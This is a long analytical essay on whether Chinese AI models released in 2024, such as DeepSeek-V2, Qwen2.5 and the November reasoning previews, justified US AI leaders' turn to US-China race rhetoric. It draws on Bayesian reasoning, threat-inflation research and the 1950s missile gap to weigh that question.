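# Did Chinese AI progress in 2024 justify a change of strategy by US AI company leaders?

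## What changed in how AI company leaders spoke about China in 2024?

In 2024 the heads of several US AI companies began to describe AI development as a contest between democracies and autocracies, above all between the United States and China. A year earlier they had mostly spoken in public about dangers that all countries shared and would have to manage together. What these leaders say about China can shape policy, because their companies build many of the world's most capable AI systems and they regularly advise US politicians on chips, electricity and regulation. One explanation is that Chinese developers advanced so far that the American leaders sincerely changed their view of what the US should do.

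### Two statements from 2024 and the language of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an article in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. As Jason Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024), Altman described a choice, with "no third option", between AI that the US and its allies develop and share, and AI that authoritarian governments use to strengthen their hold on power. He called for a US-led coalition, better protection against the theft of AI models, many more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. The day before, he had told Axios (2024) that governments were not yet taking the matter seriously enough.

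Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay on the good that AI could do. In a section on peace and governance, he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI, keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of both men, attributes the same position to them, that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

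Public statements in 2023 had a different emphasis. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects. They did not mention China. Eight days later, on 30 May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists professors from Chinese universities among the other signatories.

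In June 2023 Altman spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing. He praised China's AI researchers and said that making advanced systems safe would take the best minds from around the world, according to The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* (2023) reported about a dozen well-known British and American participants, and representatives of Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia also spoke. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which commits them to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK government (2023), which hosted the summit, named both the US and China among the leading AI nations present.

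Rivalry between countries was already one of several themes in how AI company leaders spoke in 2023, and in 2024 it became the frame for the others. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI in both years, finds that industry witnesses frequently invoked competition and hostility between countries. Altman's July 2024 article still mentioned his earlier proposal for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but now as part of a strategy for a US-led coalition.

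Observers disagree about why company leaders changed how they spoke about China. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* (GZERO Media, 2024), Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says that Altman wanted the government to treat AI as a "national champion", and that every emerging technology sector wants this when it seeks subsidies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher critic, who argues that the US-China race began as a fiction and that many of its promoters stand to gain investment and looser rules from it. People can sincerely hold beliefs that benefit them, so the benefit to the companies does not settle why their leaders' language changed.

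This framing was still in use in 2026, when Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US defends its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the US government fails to act and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic also said that it supports talking to China about safety where possible, and that it expects such talks to go best if the US is ahead.

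### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, translate, program and answer questions. Governments used "frontier" in this relative sense at Bletchley. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sets out several definitions, some based on dangerous abilities and others on the computing power used in training, and finds no agreement among them. The relative sense suits a comparison between countries, but because the frontier moves, a Chinese model can be far better than its predecessor and still be further behind the frontier.

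To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and offers access through a website or a programming interface. Open weights matter to the argument about China because Chinese developers can study and build on weights that American companies publish, and businesses in other countries can run open-weight Chinese models on their own machines.

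Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). More compute generally makes better models possible, and governments can restrict access to it because the most suitable chips come from a small number of companies. Since October 2022, US export controls have limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, justified them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by citing China's military use of such chips, its surveillance of its own citizens, and its wish to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government was therefore treating Chinese AI as a security problem almost two years before Altman's article.

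A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, for example a few hundred programming problems or university-level science questions. Most comparisons between Chinese and American models rest on benchmarks. These comparisons need some care because developers choose which scores to publish, and test questions sometimes leak into a model's training text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also call AI abilities "jagged", meaning that a leading system may manage some very hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. Two models can therefore get similar scores on one benchmark and very different scores on another.

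### The developers

Four American developers matter most here. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, set off the current commercial rush when it launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021; its models are called Claude. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from London. Unlike the other three, Meta, which owns Facebook, published the weights of its main models, the Llama series, in 2024.

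On the Chinese side, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou and publishes the weights of its main models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, develops the large Qwen family of models, many of them open-weight. The other three are start-ups. Moonshot makes the chatbot Kimi, Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and 01.AI is Kai-Fu Lee's company. Lee once ran Google's business in China.

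In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy, that three to five US companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had now joined them. He thought DeepSeek's ability to stay there would depend on how many chips it could get.

### Four parts of a threat claim

A warning about China usually combines claims about where China stands in AI, how fast it is advancing, what it intends, and what would happen if it took the lead. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a speaker can be right about some and wrong about others.

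China's present standing is the easiest to measure, usually by the capability gap, which is how many months earlier the US frontier reached the level of the best Chinese model. Altman wrote in his article that the US led.

He was worried about speed, and wrote that continued American leadership was far from guaranteed because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and overtake the United States. Supporting that claim takes at least two measurements at different times and some reason to expect the trend to continue. An observer can't tell from a single impressive model whether a country is gaining or slipping, because even a country that is close behind may be losing ground. A developer that matches last year's frontier may also lack the chips to match next year's.

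The document people cite most on China's intent is the national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. Altman cited its central goal. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aims for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its purposes include national defence, economic growth, medical care, the courts and the care of an ageing population. The State Council also admitted in the plan that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

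Wanting to lead an industry by 2030 is different from planning to build AGI first and use it against other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the US to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It also warns that if Americans come to believe there is a race, China may feel compelled to join one. Public behaviour is weak evidence for or against secret programmes.

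The remaining claim is about how a Chinese lead would affect everyone else. Altman predicted that authoritarian states, if they led in AI, would force companies to hand over user data and would develop new ways of spying and new cyberweapons. Amodei feared that autocracies would use AI for propaganda and surveillance at home and would overpower democracies abroad. These are judgements about how governments use power, and benchmark scores cannot confirm or refute them. How much someone fears a Chinese lead need not depend on how close they think China is. Someone who thinks it is three years behind may still regard a Chinese lead as a catastrophe to prevent.

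This distinction bears on whether Chinese progress changed the leaders' minds. An attentive reader in 2024 could learn a good deal from new models about China's standing and speed, but very little about its intentions or what life would be like if it led in AI. In the passage that sets out his entente strategy, Amodei gave no estimate of how close China was and argued almost entirely from what would follow if autocracies led. He could have made the same kind of argument in 2022.

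### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council releases its national AI plan, with goals up to 2030. |
| October 2022 | The US introduces export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT. |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders propose an international inspection authority; Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the statement on extinction risk. |
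| June 2023 | Altman addresses the Beijing conference and asks for Chinese help with AI safety. |
| November 2023 | The US and China both join the Bletchley Declaration. |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases its open-weight model DeepSeek-V2. |
| July 2024 | Altman's article appears in *The Washington Post*. |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*. |
| November 2024 | The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a programme to develop AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. |
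| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that works through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. |

Altman and Amodei wrote their warnings in July and October 2024, months before DeepSeek-R1 made Chinese AI front-page news around the world. If Chinese progress prompted them, it was progress that was already visible by then. Amodei, at least, was following it. He told ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable developer in China.

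## How can a genuine change of view be told from a useful argument?

Whether the leaders meant their warnings is a separate question from whether the evidence supported them. Suppose an executive tells Congress that Chinese developers are six months behind. If she has studied their models and believes the figure, and good tests support it, she is sincere and the evidence supports her claim. If she believes it because of one striking benchmark score, and the test questions had leaked into the model's training text, she is sincere but her view is unjustified. If she privately thinks the gap is two years and says six months to win a subsidy, she is insincere, even if good tests that she never read support six months. If those tests support two years instead, her claim is both insincere and unsupported.

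A warning can be well founded even if a leader profited from giving it. A later Chinese success would not show that the leader believed the warning at the time.

### Three explanations and a mixed case

Three hypotheses could explain why a leader's language changed in 2024. The first, *strategic update*, is that new evidence changed the leader's mind about what the US should do. The second, *standing conviction*, is that the leader already held this view of China and only stated it more forcefully. The third, *instrumental use*, is that the leader invoked China because doing so helped win money, contracts or favorable policy, whatever the leader believed.

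A real change of view can leave a clear record. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the debate before the Iraq war, Kaufmann (2004) describes the case of the analyst Kenneth Pollack. In 1999 Pollack and two co-authors wrote that there was no better alternative to containing Saddam Hussein. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, he published a book that made the case for invasion. It is hard to explain the book as a view he had held all along. But the reversal does not show that his new view was sound. Kaufmann examined seven of Hussein's decisions that Pollack had offered as signs of recklessness and found that none strongly supported that reading.

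Instrumental use is harder to document, because a useful argument looks the same whether or not the speaker believes it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. The essay shows what he used the claim for, but not whether he believes it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that some promoters of the race probably believe in it and that others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

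Motivated belief is a mixed case, in which people come to believe what serves them. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) describes biases that arise when people protect their egos or justify earlier decisions. These biases help explain how leaders who look self-serving can sincerely think they are acting for the nation. A chief executive who needs power plants and light regulation may find the case for a race more convincing than someone who needs neither would.

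Self-interest can also shape a debate without changing anyone's mind. According to an account of US threat inflation published by the Cato Institute, a few groups get the benefits of an expansive foreign policy while the costs are spread across everyone else, so the groups that benefit do most of the talking. If that is right, a large number of warnings is weaker evidence of a threat than it seems, even if everyone giving them is sincere.

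### Why a public warning settles so little

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move us between hypotheses. Take the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, multiply it by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(evidence given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

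This example uses invented numbers and an imaginary chief executive. The hypotheses start out equally likely. The executive publishes a warning about China, and a court case later reveals an old private letter containing the same warning.

| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of a public warning | After the warning | Chance of the old letter | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic update | 33% | 90% | 35% | 10% | 12% |
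| Standing conviction | 33% | 80% | 31% | 60% | 64% |
| Instrumental use | 33% | 90% | 35% | 20% | 24% |

The warning is weak evidence of a change of view, because a leader would probably issue one whether they had changed their mind, had always thought this way, or wanted a contract. The letter is much stronger evidence that the leader always held this view, because it is six times as likely in that case as it would be if they had changed their mind. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on this ratio, not on how dramatic the evidence is.

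The calculation simplifies by treating the hypotheses as mutually exclusive and assuming that, under each one, the warning doesn't change the probability of the letter. Different starting numbers would change the result, but they wouldn't make the warning more informative.

### Five tests that separate the hypotheses

The same reasoning shows what to look for: evidence that one hypothesis makes likely and another makes unlikely.

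| Test | Strategic update | Standing conviction | Instrumental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The language changes soon after news about Chinese AI | The same view appears years earlier | The language changes when money or a law is at stake |
| Evidence cited | Particular Chinese models, chips or measurements | The character of the Chinese government, or of autocracy | Whatever suits the audience |
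| Private and public statements | Both change, at about the same time | Both show the same concern throughout | The alarm is louder in public |
| Costly action | The leader backs measures that hurt the company | The same | The leader backs only measures that help it |
| Contrary evidence | The leader becomes less worried | The worry stays, because it never rested on the capability gap | The conclusion stays and the reasons change |

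The timing of a leader's statements and the evidence they cite are the best ways to tell whether new events changed their view or they already held it. Willingness to make sacrifices for the view doesn't help with this, since anyone sincere might make them, but it does help show that the leader isn't just using the argument because it is useful. Motivated belief is harder to detect, because someone who believes what suits them says the same thing in private as in public and may even make sacrifices for it. The signs, if there are any, are that the leader's change of view follows their interests more closely than the news, and that they treat welcome and unwelcome facts differently.

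Each test can mislead. New Chinese models, a US presidential election and the companies' growing need for electricity all came within months of each other in 2024, so any of them could explain a change in how company leaders spoke that year.

Private statements also vary in quality as evidence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a report that President Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning in AI. This is evidence that their concern was not just for show. But the officials were speaking to journalists, whom they may also have wanted to persuade. Messages that nobody expected to become public are better evidence.

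Supporting a measure is a sign of a genuine change of view only if the speaker gives something up by doing so. A developer that buys chips and sells none gives up little by supporting limits on chip sales to China. *Against racing to AGI* describes OpenAI arguing that rules on copyrighted material would hurt the US in a race with China. That argument may be correct, but OpenAI gave up nothing by making it, so it is no sign of sincerity.

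### Threat inflation and the missile gap

Political scientists have a term for warnings that outrun the evidence. Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Kaufmann lists four signs, any one of which distinguishes it from ordinary caution:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
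- worst-case assertions about several questions that have little to do with one another
- double standards in weighing intelligence, so that the alarming reports count for more
- circular logic, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from the weapons

These signs mostly concern how well a claim fits the evidence, although the term sounds like an accusation of lying. People can inflate a threat that they really fear. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes a long tradition of overstatement when leaders prepare the public for great effort and sacrifice.

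The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a good case for trying the tests, because historians now have both the secret estimates and the true numbers. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the US. A table by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, compares the forecasts with what happened. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers by the middle of 1961, but they had only four, fewer than the US. In September 1961 the agencies used satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel's reports to cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25.

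The alarm about missiles looks like an update by timing alone, since it followed a Soviet missile test and a satellite, but the fear and even its size were older. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, Air Force intelligence had earlier predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because it calculated that the Soviets would need that many to hit their targets in the US. The bombers never appeared. After Sputnik, the estimators replaced the bombers with missiles and kept the figure of 500.

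There was little evidence for the figure. Air Force analysts based it on factory floor space, assumptions about how fast production would improve, and a firm belief about Soviet aims. Kaplan writes that they accepted whatever seemed to confirm that belief, which is close to Kaufmann's circular logic.

The high American estimates, though, appeared in secret documents as well as in speeches, so most of the estimators presumably believed them. By contrast, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in public about mass production of missiles while, according to the Soviet colonel, his own senior generals considered the first missile a failure.

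The Air Force's resistance to underground shelters for its bombers suggests that its warnings about Soviet missiles were not entirely sincere. If those missiles were about to threaten American bomber bases, shelters were an obvious precaution. Air Force officers said that shelters would cost too much, perhaps $10 billion or more, and might not protect against radiation. Kaplan thinks they really objected because shelters would have weakened the case for dispersing the bombers and keeping some in the air, both of which brought the Air Force more money and aircraft.

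In 1958, the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, correctly saw that six tests were too few to lead to hundreds of working missiles within a few years. He concluded that the CIA must have missed many tests, and persuaded Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of President Eisenhower with an eye on the 1960 election. A committee looked for the missing tests and found no evidence to support the claim. Over the following months, the CIA's director and his staff came to doubt the forecast of hundreds of missiles instead of the test count, and began to give it up. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, argued that the Soviets had hidden their missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

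Different explanations fit different people. The CIA's analysts seem to have been sincere, mistaken and slow to update. Lanphier and some Air Force officers more likely either believed what suited their interests or used the argument because it was useful, and it is hard to tell which so long afterwards.

Contributors to the collection also disagree on whether the estimates were justified. Bird and Bird call them "reasonable, although erroneous", while Kaplan sees no hard evidence behind them. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a draft talking paper, says that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the Soviet surge and public comparisons with American plans, though the CIA had its own reputation to protect.

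The Army and Navy's estimate is a reason to be careful about arguing from motive. Their interest was as obvious as the Air Force's, since they competed with it for money and a small Soviet missile force suited them, but it happened to favor a more accurate estimate. With the same data, they projected only about 50 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, which was still far too high but much closer to the truth.

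The comparison with AI is limited because claims about China's standing are far easier to check. Outsiders can test an open-weight Chinese model themselves, whereas no American analyst had ever seen a Soviet ICBM.

### When a small probability is enough

Forceful language alone does not show that someone is exaggerating a danger, because a strong policy can make sense even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing the AI lead to China would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a policy would halve the probability of that loss but do 20 units of harm itself. If the probability is 10%, the policy lowers it to 5%, which prevents an expected 50 units of harm. The policy is worth adopting at any probability above 4%, so even someone who is 95% sure that the US will keep its lead should want it.

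On the hypothesis of strategic update, modest Chinese progress could therefore produce a large and honest change in what a leader recommends. A leader whose estimate rises from 3% to 5% crosses the threshold and should change strategy. Thrall and Cramer report a related defence from realists, the school of international relations that stresses how little states can know about one another's intentions. Realists argue that leaders who prepare for the worst are often just being responsible, and that much of what critics call threat inflation is disagreement about how likely the worst case is.

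This argument is good but dangerous, because it can be used to justify almost any policy if nobody has to state the probability. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, asked the UN Security Council whether the world should take the risk that Saddam Hussein would one day use weapons of mass destruction. Kaufmann points out that, according to an intelligence estimate from four months earlier, an unprovoked attack of that kind on the US was unlikely.

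The sum must also include the dangers the policy creates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing makes war more likely and leaves less time to learn how to control very capable systems. If the policy in the example raised the probability of an equally bad disaster by four percentage points, that would add 40 units to the 20 already counted against it. The total of 60 would exceed the benefit of 50, so the policy would no longer be worth it. A leader who relies on high stakes should therefore give the public a rough probability for each danger, and should not describe China as close behind if the argument would work just as well with China far behind.

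### What people could know at the time

The forecast was 200 Soviet launchers and the actual number was four. The forecasters can't fairly be blamed for not having seen satellite photographs, because the first usable ones of the Soviet Union date from August 1960, six months after the forecast. But they did have a count of test flights. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by the summer of 1959 and found 25, which it took as a sign of a deliberate pace. It is fair to ask how much weight the forecasters should have given that count.

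It also matters what information each person had. Eisenhower resisted the alarm partly because he knew about secret U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union, which he could not tell Symington about. According to Kaplan, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against what they thought were low figures of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

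AI company leaders in 2024 may also have known things that the public did not, for instance from their own tests of Chinese models, and may not have known what intelligence agencies knew. DeepSeek-R1 came too late to justify the warnings made that year. Similarly, a measurement from 2026 counts against those warnings only if people could have made it, or something like it, in 2024. Later events can still help in judging a leader's sincerity, because they show how the leader responded when the facts changed.

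## What did the Chinese models released in 2024 show?

The Chinese models that made the strongest impression in 2024 came out in November and December, after the best-known warnings, Altman's article of 25 July and Amodei's essay of 11 October. In July, the main evidence of Chinese progress was three releases: a cheap model with an unusual design from DeepSeek, an open-weight model from Alibaba that was about as good as the original GPT-4, and a video generator from Kuaishou, a short-video company.

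| Release in 2024 | Model and developer | Parameters | Access | Warnings already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | 236 billion, 21 billion active | Open weights | None |
| June | Kling (Kuaishou) | — | Kuaishou's own app | None |
| 7 June | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | Open weights | None |
| 19 September | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | Open weights, with conditions on commercial use | Altman's |
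| 16 October | Yi-Lightning (01.AI) | — | Programming interface | Both |
| November | Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | 52 billion active | Open weights | Both |
| 20 November | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | — | Chat website | Both |
| 27 November | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 32.5 billion | Open weights, permissive licence | Both |
| December | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | Open weights | Both |

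A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with few active parameters is cheaper to run than its total size suggests.

### What people could see by July

*Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models, describes DeepSeek-V2 as the strongest open-weight model of its sparse design when it came out. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)*, a page in the research group's database, ranks it fifth of the 54 models tracked at its release on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI calculated the scores later, but people could have run most of the underlying tests in May 2024.

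Fifth place slightly overstates V2's standing. V2 tied with Llama 3-70B, which Meta had released three weeks earlier and also given away. Six days after V2 came out, OpenAI released GPT-4o. When DeepSeek later tested both models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o got 50% right and V2 got 35%.

V2 drew more attention in China for its price, about one seventieth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* credits the company with starting a price war on its own. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) describes the cuts other companies made that May. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, offered its best model for about a hundredth of a US cent per 1,000 tokens, Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97%, and Baidu made two smaller models free for businesses. The article does not mention DeepSeek, which suggests the company was still little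 known outside the field.

Large companies can sell below cost to win customers, so these prices are weak evidence of technical progress. DeepSeek's low price is stronger evidence because the company published the design that made its model cheap to run.

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B followed on 7 June. According to Epoch AI's *Qwen2-72B*, it ranked sixth of 59 models at its release, tied with the original version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, it matched GPT-4o mini, a small model OpenAI released a week before Altman's article. It solved 39% of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, while GPT-4o mini solved 53%. Still, by July anyone could download a Chinese model roughly equal to the world's leading model of March 2023.

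Kuaishou opened its video generator, Kling, to users in June. OpenAI had shown its own generator, Sora, in February but did not release it to the public until December. Kling was therefore evidence that Chinese companies could compete in areas other than language and could sometimes bring a product to the public first, but not that they had found the method first, since OpenAI had already demonstrated Sora.

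### Why DeepSeek-V2 was cheap to run

Most language models pass each token through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network processes the result. In a dense model such as Qwen2-72B, every token uses the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This lets the model store a great deal of knowledge without the computation needed to use all of it for every token.

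DeepSeek explains the design most fully in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), since V3 kept V2's architecture with some changes. A typical layer of V3 has 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. The layer handles a token in four steps:

1. A router compares the token's vector *u* (the list of numbers that represents it) with a learned vector *e* for each expert. The result is a score between 0 and 1, *s* = sigmoid(*u* · *e*).
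2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of those eight scores by their sum, which gives weights that add up to one.
4. The layer runs the shared expert and the eight chosen experts, multiplies the eight outputs by their weights, and adds everything to the token's vector.

V3 therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%. For V2 the share was about 9%.

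Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. If this happens early in training, the other experts learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. For V3, DeepSeek added a correction to each expert's score. The correction falls by 0.001 after a training step in which the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 after one in which it received too few. It affects only which experts the router picks, so the weights in the third step still come from the original scores.

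DeepSeek tested this by training a model of 229 billion parameters with and without the correction. With it, the model scored 46% instead of 40% on a programming benchmark and 75% instead of 71% on school mathematics, but about one point lower on MMLU.

V2 also saved memory. For each earlier token, attention uses a *key*, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a *value*, which holds the information to pass on. To produce the next token, the model compares a *query* with all the keys and blends the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. It stores old keys and values to avoid recomputing them, so memory use grows with the length of the conversation.

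Each layer of V3 runs attention 128 times in parallel, with keys and values that are each 128 numbers long. Standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values into 512 numbers and stores those with 64 more that record the token's position. That makes 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer. The model then computes the full keys and values from the compressed version, using matrices learned in training.

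The saving matters most for long texts. V3 has 61 layers and can handle about 128,000 tokens at once. At two bytes per number, standard attention would need about 512 gigabytes to store the keys and values for a text of that length, while DeepSeek's method needs 9. The H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Many rival models already reduced this storage in other ways, so DeepSeek's advantage over them was smaller. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the reduction as up to 93.3%.

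DeepSeek used both the experts and the compressed attention in V2, which it described in a public paper in May. Technical staff at any US lab could have read about them more than two months before Altman's article.

### Qwen2.5, Yi-Lightning and Hunyuan-Large

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 on 19 September, in sizes from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. It trained the family on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2. Most sizes came under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets businesses use and change a model freely. But *More, Better Open Source Options* notes that the largest model required a special arrangement for commercial use.

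Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* ranks the largest Qwen2.5 model sixth of 75 at its release, level with a closed model OpenAI had released six weeks earlier. On the hardest MATH problems, it scored 63% and the OpenAI model 53%. It looks weaker on tests that depend on broad knowledge or practical work. When DeepSeek compared it with the May version of GPT-4o, it answered 9% of short factual questions correctly, against GPT-4o's 38%, and fixed 24% of real software bugs, against 39%.

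This was the most impressive Chinese language model available when Amodei published his essay in October. But a week before its release, on 12 September, OpenAI had launched o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. No Chinese developer had yet shown anything similar. An observer in early October could reasonably have concluded that China was catching up with one generation of American models just as the next arrived.

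Yi-Lightning, from Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI, first appeared on the Chatbot Arena ranking five days after Amodei's essay. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read the answers of competing models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) lists the model in sixth place overall with a rating of 1287, just ahead of the May version of GPT-4o with 1285.

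On the usual chess scale, the higher-rated side's expected share of wins is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. A two-point difference gives 50.3%, so voters had practically no preference between the two models. That was a good result for a start-up, though the American model was five months old. Voters also favor answers they like to read, which may not be the correct ones.

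Another of 01.AI's results shows how much scores depend on the scoring method. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, one AI model judges the answers of others. 01.AI used GPT-4o as the judge and reported 92.9 for GPT-4o itself and 91.8 for Yi-Lightning. DeepSeek used an older OpenAI model as the judge and reported only 80.4 for the same version of GPT-4o. The choice of judge, and perhaps other details of the set-up, made a difference of 12 points, which is larger than most of the leads that developers advertise.

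In November, *Hunyuan-Large* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Tencent, the company behind WeChat. The model used 52 billion parameters for each token, more than V3 would a month later. Its release mattered mainly because Tencent joined Alibaba, another large Chinese company, in giving away a big general-purpose model, which showed that progress did not depend on DeepSeek alone.

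### The reasoning previews of November

DeepSeek (2024) announced DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. It reported that the model performed at o1-preview's level on MATH and on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. People could use the model on DeepSeek's website, and the company promised to release open models later. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview a week after DeepSeek's announcement. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described Alibaba's model as "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work on o1.

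These two previews are the best evidence from 2024 of how fast Chinese developers could follow US companies. Alibaba had needed fifteen months to match the original GPT-4, but two companies produced working versions of a new kind of model in about ten weeks. They had little to copy, because OpenAI had not published its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, by contrast, displayed its model's reasoning as it worked.

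DeepSeek's model also reproduced the main discovery behind o1, that a model gives better answers if it has more time to think. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model solved 21% of AIME problems when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens to reason and 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. Such a model can improve without becoming larger, although each answer takes longer and costs more.

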